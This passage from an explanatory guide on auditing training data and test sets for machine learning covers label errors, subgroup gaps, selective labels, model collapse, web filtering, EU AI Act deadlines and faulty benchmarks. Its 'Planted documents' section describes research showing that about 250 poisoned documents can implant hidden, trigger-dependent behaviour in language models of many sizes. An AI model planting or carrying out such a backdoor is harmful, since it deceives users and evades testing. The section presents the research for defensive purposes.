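An audit of HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers, shows the gap between planted errors and real ones. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, July 2026) examined the dataset's 160,800 training pairs. The researchers estimated that even 100 retrainings, far too few for reliable Shapley values, would take 2,600 hours of graphics-processor time, whereas their shortcut took 9.7 hours. A language model calculated how probable the human's choice was, first with no example and then after reading one similar pair with its label.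 The researchers repeated this with 15 similar pairs and flagged the 8,500 choices whose average change in probability stood out most from their neighbours'.

An LLM judge then compared each flagged pair with the neighbour that contradicted it most. It identified 3,873 faulty pairs among the flagged pairs and these neighbours. In one test data example, someone who had been drinking asked whether they could drive. The annotator preferred the answer that suggested trying to drive as a test over the one that recommended a bus or a taxi.

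The judge found fault with 32.4% of the flagged pairs and 14.9% of pairs picked at random, so the scoring was only 2.2 times as good as random picking. If 14.9% holds for the whole dataset, about 24,000 pairs are faulty, and the flagged list contains roughly 2,750 of them, or 11%. The advantage was smaller in the separate test data, where the judge found fault with 31.5% of flagged pairs and 18.4% of random ones. A simpler method, which picks the pairs that a model fits worst partway through training, ranked the faulty pairs slightly better, but it requires training the model first.

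A language model also made these judgements, and no person relabelled the pairs. For the test data, the researchers added two LLM judges from other companies. One judge alone had found 191 errors, but at least two judges agreed on only 118 of them, and all three agreed on 38.

### Asking several language models

Language models can also review labels without being trained on the dataset. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) asked four models to label whether texts in four datasets were consistent with their sources, giving each model four wordings of the instructions. Where the models' combined label differed from the original, two of the researchers judged the example without seeing either label.

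Between 6% and 21% of the original labels were wrong, depending on the dataset. With 160 examples per dataset, the lower confidence limit for the worst one was 15.8%. When the models' combined confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong, compared with 51% for confident learning in the ten test sets. Using more models and wordings also found more errors.

But the researchers kept every label that the models agreed with, so they could not find mistakes that the models and annotators shared. Adding more models helps little, because models also share mistakes with each other. By Kohli's formula, no number of similar LLM judges would be worth more than about 2.6 independent ones. Weighting the better judges more heavily closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel of nine and independent judges.

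*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on questions about Colombian law. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar errors.

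The office could use language models to choose which letters a caseworker reads first, but a person should decide whether each label is wrong. Someone should also check a random sample of the letters where the models' labels match the original.

### Removing, relabelling, down-weighting or leaving alone

Suppose 1,000 of the 20,000 labels are wrong. A checking system flags 800 of them, along with 950 (5%) of the 19,000 correct ones. The office could handle the 1,750 flagged letters in several ways.

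| What the office does | Wrong labels afterwards | Share of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves everything alone | 1,000 | 5.0% |
| Switches every flagged label | 1,150 | 5.8% |
| Counts flagged letters at half weight | 1,000 | 3.1% by weight |
| Removes flagged letters | 200 | 1.1% |
| Has a person correct them, without mistakes | 200 | 1.0% |

Switching every flagged label automatically adds errors here, because it corrects 800 labels and replaces 950 correct ones with the cleaning model's mistakes. With two possible labels, switching reduces errors only if more than half of the flags are right. In HH-RLHF, it would have added errors, since only 32.4% of the flags were right even according to the LLM judge. More than half of Nahum and colleagues' most confident flags were right, and in their training experiments, switching those labels worked better than removing the examples.

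Down-weighting keeps a doubtful letter in training but reduces the size of the corrections it makes to the model's weights. This limits the damage from a wrong label without discarding a correct one, and suits letters that nobody has time to read. Removal reduces the share of errors more but can leave too few urgent letters. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang therefore gave the remaining examples of each class extra weight to make up for those they had removed.

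The measured gains from cleaning vary widely. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), removing flagged examples and retraining raised accuracy in all 22 noisy settings, by 11.5 points on average. Removing the same number at random changed accuracy by less than two points either way. The largest gains, of 28 to 47 points, came where 60% of the labels were wrong in a random pattern. About 94% of the examples removed had wrong labels, a far higher share than anyone has achieved on HH-RLHF.

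Real data have produced smaller gains, and sometimes none. Nahum and colleagues gained up to 4% by handling the labels that conflicted with their language models' predictions. Song and colleagues corrected or removed the faulty pairs in HH-RLHF, and accuracy on a corrected test rose from 69.2% to 69.8% in one training run. When they repeated the last part of training five times with each version of the data, the average gain was only 0.15 percentage points.

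*Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicts which of 870,514 apps will disappear from Google's app store. Neither removing nor switching suspect labels improved the model. Three detectors agreed on only 7,598 suspects, under 1% of the data, and removing them made almost no difference. Removing the larger group flagged by one detector lowered the model's score from 0.79 to 0.77, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. But the test labels probably contained the same errors as the training labels, so the test may have failed to show some of the benefit.

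Removing flagged examples often gives similar results to relabelling them. *Training Gradient Boosted Decision Trees on Tabular Data Containing Label Noise* (2024) found little difference between the two when 30% of the labels were wrong, although about half of the examples its method chose for relabelling later in training already had correct labels. People also make mistakes when they relabel. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) assumes that every flagged example gets its correct label, but acknowledges that relabelling can introduce new errors in practice.

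If the office's sample suggests that 2% of labels are wrong in no particular pattern, the office can reasonably leave the training data alone and spend its caseworkers' time on the test letters. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller also recommend prioritising good test labels when money is short. If the errors follow a pattern, such as being concentrated in long letters, a caseworker should reread every letter in that group, whether or not the software flagged it.

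### When cleaning removes the wrong cases

The 950 correctly labelled letters in the table would not be a random selection, because software flags labels that are hard to predict, whether the label is wrong or the case is unusual. Suppose only ten of the 20,000 letters describe domestic abuse without using any of the usual words, and careful caseworkers marked all ten urgent. A model trained on so few will probably classify them as "not urgent", and automatic cleaning would then delete the only examples that could have corrected this error.

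Methods for finding wrong labels can also flag examples with no apparent error. Confident learning flagged a photograph labelled "airliner" because it showed the runway from inside the cockpit. It also flagged one-star music reviews such as "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", because the simple model it used could not recognise sarcasm. Ghorbani and Zou calculated the value of patient records from 22 British health centres for predicting colon cancer, and the records from Nottingham had a clearly negative value. This was probably because patients with cancer were noticeably older than the others elsewhere, but not in Nottingham. Nothing suggests that the Nottingham records were wrong.

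*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that detectors confuse examples of rare classes with mislabelled ones, and that calibration helps. Calibrating a model means adjusting its probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the cases it rates at 0.7 turn out to be positive. On a set of Amazon reviews, the final model scored 0.67 both without filtering and with ordinary filtering, but about 0.85 with filtering after calibration. On several other datasets calibration made little difference.

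As a safeguard, Song and colleagues never deleted a pair with few close neighbours in the dataset. This protected the most isolated 1.5% of pairs and left only 39 known faulty ones in place. The office could do the same, and have a caseworker read any rare letter the software flags. It should also keep the original labels, record every change, and compare the share of each kind of letter it has removed. If cleaning deletes 2% of short letters and 15% of long ones, someone should read the deleted long ones before the office trains the model again.

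## Checking where the data came from and what they leave out

Even if the office corrected every label in its 20,000 letters, the model could still go wrong, because some kinds of letter may be missing from the data and some outcomes may never have been recorded. Some of the text may also come from other models, or from someone who wants the system to misbehave.

### Groups too small to affect the average

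Training reduces the total error, so a small group has little influence on the weights. Suppose the office receives 10,000 urgent letters a year, and 500 of them come from people writing in a second language. These people may write "the owner puts us out Friday" where others write "eviction". A change to the weights that catches 1% more of the other 9,500 letters gains 95 letters, while one that catches 10% more of the second-language letters gains only 50. If the two changes conflict, training will favour the first.

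The result might look like this:

| Sender writes in | Urgent letters | Caught by the model | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first language | 9,500 | 7,850 | 83% |
| A second language | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| All | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% |

The model misses 70% of the urgent second-language letters, yet catching every one of them would raise the overall figure by only 3.5 points.

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured a gap of this kind in *Gender Shades* (2018). They tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Microsoft's program classified 93.7% of the faces correctly. It made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men but misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% and 86.2% of two face benchmarks then in common use, so a good score on either was weak evidence of how well a program would do on darker-skinned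 people.

The office can check this by reporting sensitivity and specificity for each group, but its 1,000-letter test is too small for that. It would contain only about five urgent letters written in a second language. If the model caught two of them, its true sensitivity for the group could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. To measure a sensitivity of about 30% to within ten points either way, the office would need about 80 urgent letters from the group. If a tenth of the group's letters are urgent, it would have to label about 800 letters from the group to find that many, so it should sample them deliberately.

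The office should also split its results by letter length, subject and local branch, since the worst-served group may be one nobody thought of. With 20 groups, one or two may look bad by chance, and a fresh sample from those groups will show whether the problem is real.

However the office splits the letters, it won't find claimants who never write. Some of them phone instead, and others give up. The office can compare the senders with its register of claimants to see who is missing, then find out how those people ask for help.

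### Outcomes recorded only for some cases

If the office trains on outcomes, it may have them for only some of its letters. In the standard example, bail, a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and the records show whether defendants reoffended or missed a court date only for those the judge released.

Suppose a court sees 100 young defendants. Thirty have family in the courtroom who promise to look after them, and 10% of these would miss their trial if released. Half of the other 70 would. The judge releases only the 30, and the database records their age but not whether their family came. A model trained on these records would predict that 10% of young defendants miss their trial, but 38% of all 100 would. Every recorded outcome is correct, but the model would badly underestimate the risk if the court used it to decide which young defendants to release.

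Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes it as pervasive well beyond criminal justice. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls running into it at a company that made very small loans. Repayment records showed whether a model was right to reject someone a loan officer had approved, but not whether it was right to approve someone the officer had rejected, because that person never got a loan.

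One way to handle missing outcomes is to give a range for the model's default rate. Suppose loan officers approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and a model would approve 650, including 550 of the same people. Of those 550, 40 defaulted. The officers rejected the other 100, so nobody knows whether they would have repaid. The model's default rate is therefore between about 6% (40/650), if all 100 would have repaid, and about 22% (140/650), if all 100 would have defaulted.

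Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, narrowed the uncertainty by using the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. The method works if a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. Here is an invented example with 1,000 defendants per judge:

1. A lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 90 miss their trial. A stricter judge releases 800, of whom 76 do.
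2. Start with the lenient judge's 900 and have the model pick the 100 it considers riskiest.
3. Look up those 100 in the records. Suppose 35 of them missed their trial.
4. Had the court detained them, it would have released 800 people with 55 missed trials. The stricter judge released the same number with 76.

The model chose better than the stricter judge in a comparison that used only recorded outcomes. Using New York City data, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that a model could cut crime (which here mainly meant failing to return to court) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison between judges because the simulation had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. A later study also suggests that New York judges have room to improve. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms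 help judges make decisions* reports Ashesh Rambachan's estimate that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

The leniency method can't show what would happen to defendants whom even the most lenient judge detains. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections assume every kind of case has some chance of having a recorded outcome, while the law may make some offenders ineligible for bail. Developers can fill the gaps with estimates, but according to *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026), every method depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. For instance, filling in the experts' usual verdict would repeat any mistake the experts share.

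A newer approach gives decision-makers the model's advice on a randomly chosen subset of cases. As D'Amour explains, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that such a trial can measure exactly how much the advice improves people's decisions, even though many outcomes remain unknown. For a model acting alone, the trial gives only a range, though a narrower one than comparing the model with a single group of decision-makers would.

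Suppose the office learns what happened to senders only when a caseworker flagged their letter, because only flagged letters get a case file. The office could fill that gap directly by telephoning a random sample of people whose letters nobody flagged, and the calls would probably help some of them too. A court has a harder problem, because it can't release dangerous defendants at random to see what they do.

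### Text written by other models

Unusual kinds of urgent letters are scarce, so the office might ask a language model to write more. Any large language model the office buys was probably also trained partly on text that earlier models wrote. When each new model learns from the last one's output, the results can get steadily worse, a problem called model collapse.

When models are trained on text written by earlier models, rare cases tend to disappear first. Suppose 3 of 1,000 letters describe domestic abuse indirectly. A model trained on these letters writes 1,000 new ones, which become the training data for the next model, and so on. Even if every model reproduces the proportions in its training data without bias, the number of these rare letters will vary by chance from one batch to the next. There is a 5% chance that the first new batch contains none, and once a batch has none, no later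 model can learn about them. The chance that they have disappeared rises to about 39% after five rounds and 60% after ten, while a type that makes up 300 of the original 1,000 letters is almost certain to remain.

Real models don't copy perfectly. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists two sources of error that build up alongside random sampling error. The model may be unable to represent everything in the data, and the training procedure may not find the best version of the model.

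The idea became famous in 2024, when Shumailov and colleagues published experiments in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. A prompt about medieval church towers led the ninth generation to produce a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Many people took this to mean that AI text on the internet would ruin future models.

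Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied the same year that developers don't throw away their old data. In their experiments, models got worse when new text replaced the old text, but not when the two were combined. A simple regression shows why. If new data replace the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so ten rounds produce ten times as much as one. If the data accumulate, the batch from round *i* makes up only 1/*i* of the training set, and its error counts for 1/*i*² as much. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … times the error from one round, and this multiple never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds are run.

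Later work has mostly supported the distinction, with conditions. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable under pure replacement in a simple statistical model, but finds that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation works only under certain mathematical conditions. For image-generating methods, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows a case in which 10% fresh real data per round was too little to stop the model's output from drifting steadily away from the original.

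Some researchers remain unconvinced. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulation only delays collapse, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. Part of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. If it means getting worse without limit, a model whose error levels off at 1.65 times the original has not collapsed, but it is still worse than a model trained on human text alone.

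The set-ups differ too. *ForTIFAI* (2025) describes a harsher test, in which each round a model rewrites the entire old dataset and one new batch of human text is added. The original human text is therefore lost. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), from November, instead keeps all the earlier data. For the simple task of estimating the average and spread of a bell curve, it finds the exact boundary between collapse and stability, and shows that a process can stay stable even as real data's share of the total shrinks towards zero.

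A few hundred synthetic letters are a small risk for the office if it keeps the originals. The labels may be a bigger risk, because once the model is in use, caseworkers will see its flags before they decide, and next year's labels will partly repeat this year's predictions. The office should record where each letter and label came from, and set aside some letters each month for caseworkers to judge without seeing the flag. It should also test every new version on real letters of the rare kinds.

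### Planted documents

An attacker may also add documents to a dataset to change what the model learns. Security researchers used to assume that the attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to attack.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in the training data of language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. About 250 documents were enough to alter models of every size tested, although the largest had learned from over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The planted text made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

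When labelling errors are random, correct labels can outweigh them, so the percentage of wrong labels matters. A planted pattern may appear nowhere else in the data, which probably explains why adding clean text doesn't cancel its effect. The altered models also behaved normally except in circumstances the researchers had chosen, so an ordinary test would probably miss the problem.

The finding is limited because the largest of these models is small by today's standards, the planted behaviour was simple, and further training on clean text weakened the effect in a related experiment. But it means the office can't dismiss the risk just because its supplier's dataset is huge. Since testing is a weak defence, the office should control who can add or change training letters, keep a dated copy that nobody can edit, and look into any batch of near-identical letters with surprising labels. It should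 also ask what the supplier does about the same problem.

### Auditing text from the web

A caseworker can read a few hundred letters, but a large language model is trained on more web pages than anyone could read, so developers audit these collections with software.

People who build training sets usually remove duplicates early. In 2022, Lee and colleagues reported that one 61-word passage appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Repetition wastes training time and encourages a model to memorise. The office may have the same problem on a smaller scale if 400 tenants copied the same letter from a charity's website. Without a check for duplicates, near-copies could end up in both the training and test data and make the model look better than it is. But deleting 399 of the letters would remove evidence of how common the tenants' problem is. The office could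 instead keep all the copies together, in either the training data or the test data.

Removing bad text is harder. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) observes that there is no universal standard for high-quality data, and that simple rules, such as deleting any line containing the word "javascript", also remove good text. Many developers therefore train a quality classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method:

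1. Choose a set of documents to serve as examples of good text.
2. Train a classifier to tell these from ordinary web pages.
3. Score every page by how much it resembles the good examples.
4. Keep a chosen fraction with the highest scores and train the language model on that.

The classifier measures resemblance, which is only a proxy for quality. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) examines classifiers that imitate a language model's ratings of how educational a page is, on a scale from 0 to 5. Rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia could raise its score enough to get it past the filter. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) cites evidence that quality classifiers may also remove good text in dialect or colloquial language. A language model trained on what remains may have had fewer examples of the kind of writing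 common in the office's post.

### When "quality" means a better test score

Developers commonly choose between filters by training a small model on each filtered version of the data and comparing the models. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), researchers trained models with a billion weights on rival versions and ranked the filters by the models' average position across a set of benchmarks. They also read the 25 highest- and lowest-scoring documents. *MiniCPM4* (2025) applies the same idea one step earlier, choosing the classifier's examples of good text by whether they improve a language model.

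These experiments are much better than guessing, since they measure what a filter does to a model, but they are partly circular. If a developer picks the filter that raises benchmark scores and calls the surviving text "high-quality", those scores aren't independent evidence that the text is good. The circularity is explicit in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, where the same set of good documents guides the filter and then measures how well it worked. The paper also finds that the rankings of classifiers in the literature agree with benchmark data.

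Filters can even favour the benchmark questions themselves. *Gaperon* (2025) hid benchmark questions in a large collection of documents and checked how four classifiers ranked them. One classifier consistently put them near the top. If a developer keeps only that classifier's top 5% of documents, the questions stay in and are about 20 times as likely to appear in any batch of training text. The paper's own classifier showed no clear tendency to favour them, so developers can avoid the effect.

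The reasoning is only partly circular, because benchmarks measure some real skills and a filter that removes spam will help with most tasks. A fair check uses tasks that played no part in choosing the filter. The office can use its own letters for this, provided it hasn't published them. The developer should also read a random sample of what the filter removed, not just the extreme cases.

### Records that travel with the data

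Most of these checks depend on knowing who collected the data, when, and for what purpose. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, first circulated in 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a document answering these questions, much as an electronic component comes with a sheet giving its operating limits. A datasheet for the office's letters would state that caseworkers labelled them during their normal work, that each letter had one reader, and that people who phoned are missing. It would also give the date of any change in the rules on urgency.

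Documents of this kind are often missing or wrong. A study cited in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that only 44.2% of models on Hugging Face had a model card, the equivalent document for a model. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets. It found that more than 70% of datasets on popular hosting sites had no stated licence, and that more than half of the stated licences were wrong. An organisation that relies on the licence shown on a download page may therefore have no right to use the data.

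The international standard ISO/IEC 5259 covers data quality for machine learning. Its parts define terms and quality measures and set out how an organisation should manage its data. The office can use it as a checklist for a contract, but a supplier can follow a good process and still have data that don't suit the office's letters.

### What European law requires, and from when

*Article 10* of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these checks a legal duty for high-risk systems. It requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Developers must look for biases and gaps, and the data must suit the place and setting where people will use the system. An office in the EU would need legal advice on whether its model counts as high-risk. A system that judges eligibility for essential public benefits does, but one that only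 sorts letters may not.

Many guides still give August 2026 as the date for these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July.

| Duty | Date that applies now |
|---|---|
| Article 10, for stand-alone high-risk systems in areas such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 10, for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
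| High-risk systems for public authorities that were already in use before those dates | 2 August 2030, or sooner if the design changes significantly |
| Training-data summaries for general-purpose models released since 2 August 2025 | Already applies |
| Training-data summaries for older general-purpose models | 2 August 2027 |

Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* attributes the delay mainly to a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared and the rest are still in development. Following ISO/IEC 5259 therefore doesn't give a supplier that presumption.

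The July amendment also makes it easier to report results by group. To check whether a model works poorly for people of a particular ethnicity or with a particular illness, an organisation needs data that privacy law protects strictly. The AI Act already allowed developers of high-risk systems to process such data to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use those systems, and to other AI systems, if the processing is strictly necessary and safeguards are in place.

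Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the large language model the office might buy, must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that each company must fill in a standard template, naming the large public datasets it used and describing its private, user and synthetic data. For material collected from the web, the company must list the top 10% of internet domains (smaller companies can list fewer). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine companies that don't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

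In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues looked for training-data summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. They graded five documents from other developers against 242 criteria. The Swiss Apertus models got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document for its Phi-4 model, which may not have been meant as an official summary, got a D for transparency and an F for usefulness. In the part of the template about whether the developer used public datasets, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

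Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that transparency rules reveal what is in a dataset but not the practices, standards and reasons behind it. Even a complete summary would leave the office with questions, because a list of domains doesn't show which pages a quality classifier discarded or who decided what counted as good. The office should put those questions in its contract and ask the supplier for error rates on second-language and colloquial letters.

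## Checking the test: wrong answer keys, faulty grading and leaked questions

When an office asks a supplier for error rates, the supplier will often reply with a test score. A surprisingly low score, such as 61% on questions that look easy, can come from mistakes in the answer key (the reference answers for scoring the test) or from grading that rejects right answers. A surprisingly high score, such as 98% on questions that caseworkers find hard, can come from contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. Audits in 2026 found all of these faults in tests that AI companies use to compare their best models.

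### Right answers marked wrong

Physicists who work with leading AI models report that the models are strong at physics, yet these models scored poorly on physics tests. The Yale-led study *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) audited six of these tests to find out why. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics draw on existing exercises and exams. Experts wrote original questions for CMT-Benchmark, CritPt and the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a broad test of expert-level knowledge.

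For HLE and the three tests based on existing exercises, the researchers collected the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had failed. Physics PhD students then sorted the failures into three categories:

- Model error: the question and key are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
- Grader error: the model's answer is right, but the grading software or LLM judge marked it wrong.
- Benchmark error: the question or its key is faulty.

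The table shows what they found. The scores are averages over four attempts, from separate runs.

| Test | Failures reviewed | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 13.0% | 94.6% |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 | 83.0% | 92.1% |
| HLE (physics) | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 | 47.3% | 78.7% |

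On the first three tests, the test or its grading was at fault in 148 of 152 failures. One PHYBench question asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key was (√6/18)P. These are equal, but the grading software compared how the two formulas were written and scored the model's answer zero. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron took to reach a detector but gives no distance or speed. An HLE question about the angles between stars asks for a ratio that can't be negative, but the key was −√2. The model's answer, 2 − √2, was right.

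To get the corrected scores, the researchers dropped the questions with benchmark errors, ran the models again and graded them with an LLM judge that could recognise equivalent answers.

The sorting was not fully reliable. Reviewers saw a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have swayed some of them. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures and disagreed on 56 (29%). In 34 of these, they disagreed only about whether the question or the grading was at fault. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model and the other did not. A third reviewer settled every disagreement.

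### Why hard questions are so often faulty

Even a small share of faulty questions can cause most of the failures on a test. Suppose 100 of a test's 2,000 questions have wrong answer keys, and any competent model will be marked wrong on 90 of them. The table shows what happens as models get better at the 1,900 sound questions.

| Sound questions the model gets right | Failures on sound questions | Failures on wrong keys | Share of failures due to wrong keys |
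|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 380 | 90 | 19% |
| 95% | 95 | 90 | 49% |
| 99% | 19 | 90 | 83% |

The better the model, the larger the share of its failures that come from the key. This matters a great deal for tests whose builders keep only the questions that current models get wrong, as they did for HLE. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, describes the effect with a formula:

share wrong after selection = share wrong before × (share of wrong ones that survive / share of all that survive)

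Guo measured this on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, using labels that people had redone from scratch. Of the original labels, 11.1% were wrong. Guo then kept only the images that all 66 image classifiers in a group got wrong. These made up 3.8% of the total, and included about 21% of the mislabelled images but fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. The formula gives 0.111 × 0.21/0.038 = 0.61, and 61% of the kept images did have wrong labels. A builder who selects images this way is in effect running a label-error detector, much like confident learning, and keeping the images it flags.

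The effect shows up in ImageNet-Hard, a published test built from images that one model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. About half of the images came from ImageNet, and of those Guo could check, 32% had no correct label in the key. For the other sources, such as sketches, one volunteer examined 200 images and could decide on 143, of which 41% had wrong labels. Weighted by source, these rates imply that about 36% of the whole test is mislabelled. The true figure may be higher, because the volunteer missed 4 of 14 wrong labels planted as a check.

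Test builders can prevent much of this by checking the items they select. For ImageNet-A, another test built from images that models got wrong, people then picked out clear photographs of single objects. The same volunteer found wrong labels on 10% of its images, about the same share as in ImageNet.

The office would have the same problem if it built a test from the letters its old model was marked wrong on. Caseworkers would have mislabelled many of those letters after reading only the first page, and a better model would lose marks for labelling them correctly.

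### What happens when reviewers check only the failures

Reviewing only a model's failures saves time, and Ansari and colleagues did this on four of their six tests. Reviewers examined the 250 answers marked wrong but none of the 252 marked right. Such a review will almost always raise the score, because it can only change marks from wrong to right.

Checking only the questions a model got wrong can raise its score even if the model is guessing. Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and half are so ambiguous that the key is arbitrary. A guessing model gets 25 of the sound questions and 25 of the ambiguous ones right, so it scores 50%. Reviewers check the 50 it got wrong and drop the 25 that are ambiguous. The model now has 50 right out of 75, or 67%. If the reviewers had checked all the questions, they would have dropped all 50 ambiguous ones, and the score would have stayed at 50%,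 with 25 right out of 50.

On HLE, the audit dropped 86 of 202 questions, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The original score means the model got credit for about 95.5 questions. If none of that credit came from the dropped questions, its score on the remaining 116 would be 82%, so dropping questions is enough to explain the whole rise. Dropping them was right if they were faulty, but any faulty questions the model had passed stayed in. The corrected score gives it credit for about 91 of the 116 questions. If ten of those 91 answers were wrong but matched a wrong key or got past a lenient grader, the true score would be 81 out of 116, or 70%.

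The difference between scoring rules can be large, as Guo's work on ImageNet-Hard shows. The best model's accuracy rose by 8 points, from 62.5% to 70.5%, when the new labels counted as right answers alongside the old ones. It rose by just 1 point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, when only objects that people had found in the image counted. This second comparison covers the 87% of images where people had found an object from one of ImageNet's categories. The stricter scoring turned 26% of the model's original errors into successes, but also 13% of its original successes into errors.

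The inflation is probably smaller in physics, where a wrong answer is unlikely to match a wrong formula by chance, although some HLE questions are multiple-choice. The best evidence comes from CMT-Benchmark, where experts reviewed all 50 questions, including those the model had passed. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. These tests therefore do seem to badly understate the model's ability, but its 78.7% score on HLE is less certain than it appears.

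A one-sided review can also favour one model over another. The reviewers saw HLE questions selected on the basis of GPT-5.6-Sol's failures, so a faulty question that it passed and a rival failed would still count against the rival. Before the audit, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% on HLE and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 47.0%. Afterwards they scored 78.7% and 75.7%, and the way the questions were selected may explain some of that three-point gap.

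### Audits that rely on language models

Expert reviewers are expensive, so some developers use LLM judges to look for faulty questions. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic language models, describes an audit of 69,168 test questions from 15 sets. The developers collected every question that at least one of several strong models had failed. Three LLM judges from different companies then reviewed each of these questions, its options and its answer key. The developers removed a question only if all three judges found a serious fault.

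They removed 3,634 questions, or 5.3%. The share ranged from 0.6% on a test of Arab culture to 18.2% on a medical test. The most common fault was a wrong answer key. Some faults came from translation. In one arithmetic problem, a child copies out the alphabet several times, and the task is to work out how many letters the child writes. The key, 130, is based on the 26 letters of English, but someone reading the question in Arabic would use 28 and answer 140.

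Removing faulty questions raised the largest Jais model's score on the medical test by 13.7 points. Removal alone would produce about that gain, because a model that scored 62% and had failed every removed question would rise to 76% (0.62/0.818) with the same answers. This audit also could not find faults in questions that all the selected models had passed.

LLM judges also miss many faults. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol whether image labels were wrong, and counted a label as wrong only if both judges agreed. They found only one of the 14 wrong labels that the volunteer had found in ImageNet-A, and missed about a third of those in the images from ImageNet-Hard's other sources. Requiring all the judges to agree, as the Jais developers did, reduces false alarms but misses more faults.

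Repairing questions automatically is even riskier. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes a study in which language models rewrote flawed multiple-choice questions. The share of questions with at least two flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the rewriting introduced new flaws into 56% to 68% of them. Any repair that a model suggests should therefore need a caseworker's approval.

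### A coding test with both kinds of fault

SWE-bench is a test made from real bugs in public software projects. A model reads the bug report and writes a fix, and the grading software runs the project's own tests on it. In 2024, OpenAI released a version that people had checked (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). Three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and 500 made it into the new version, which became one of the most widely quoted measures of progress in AI.

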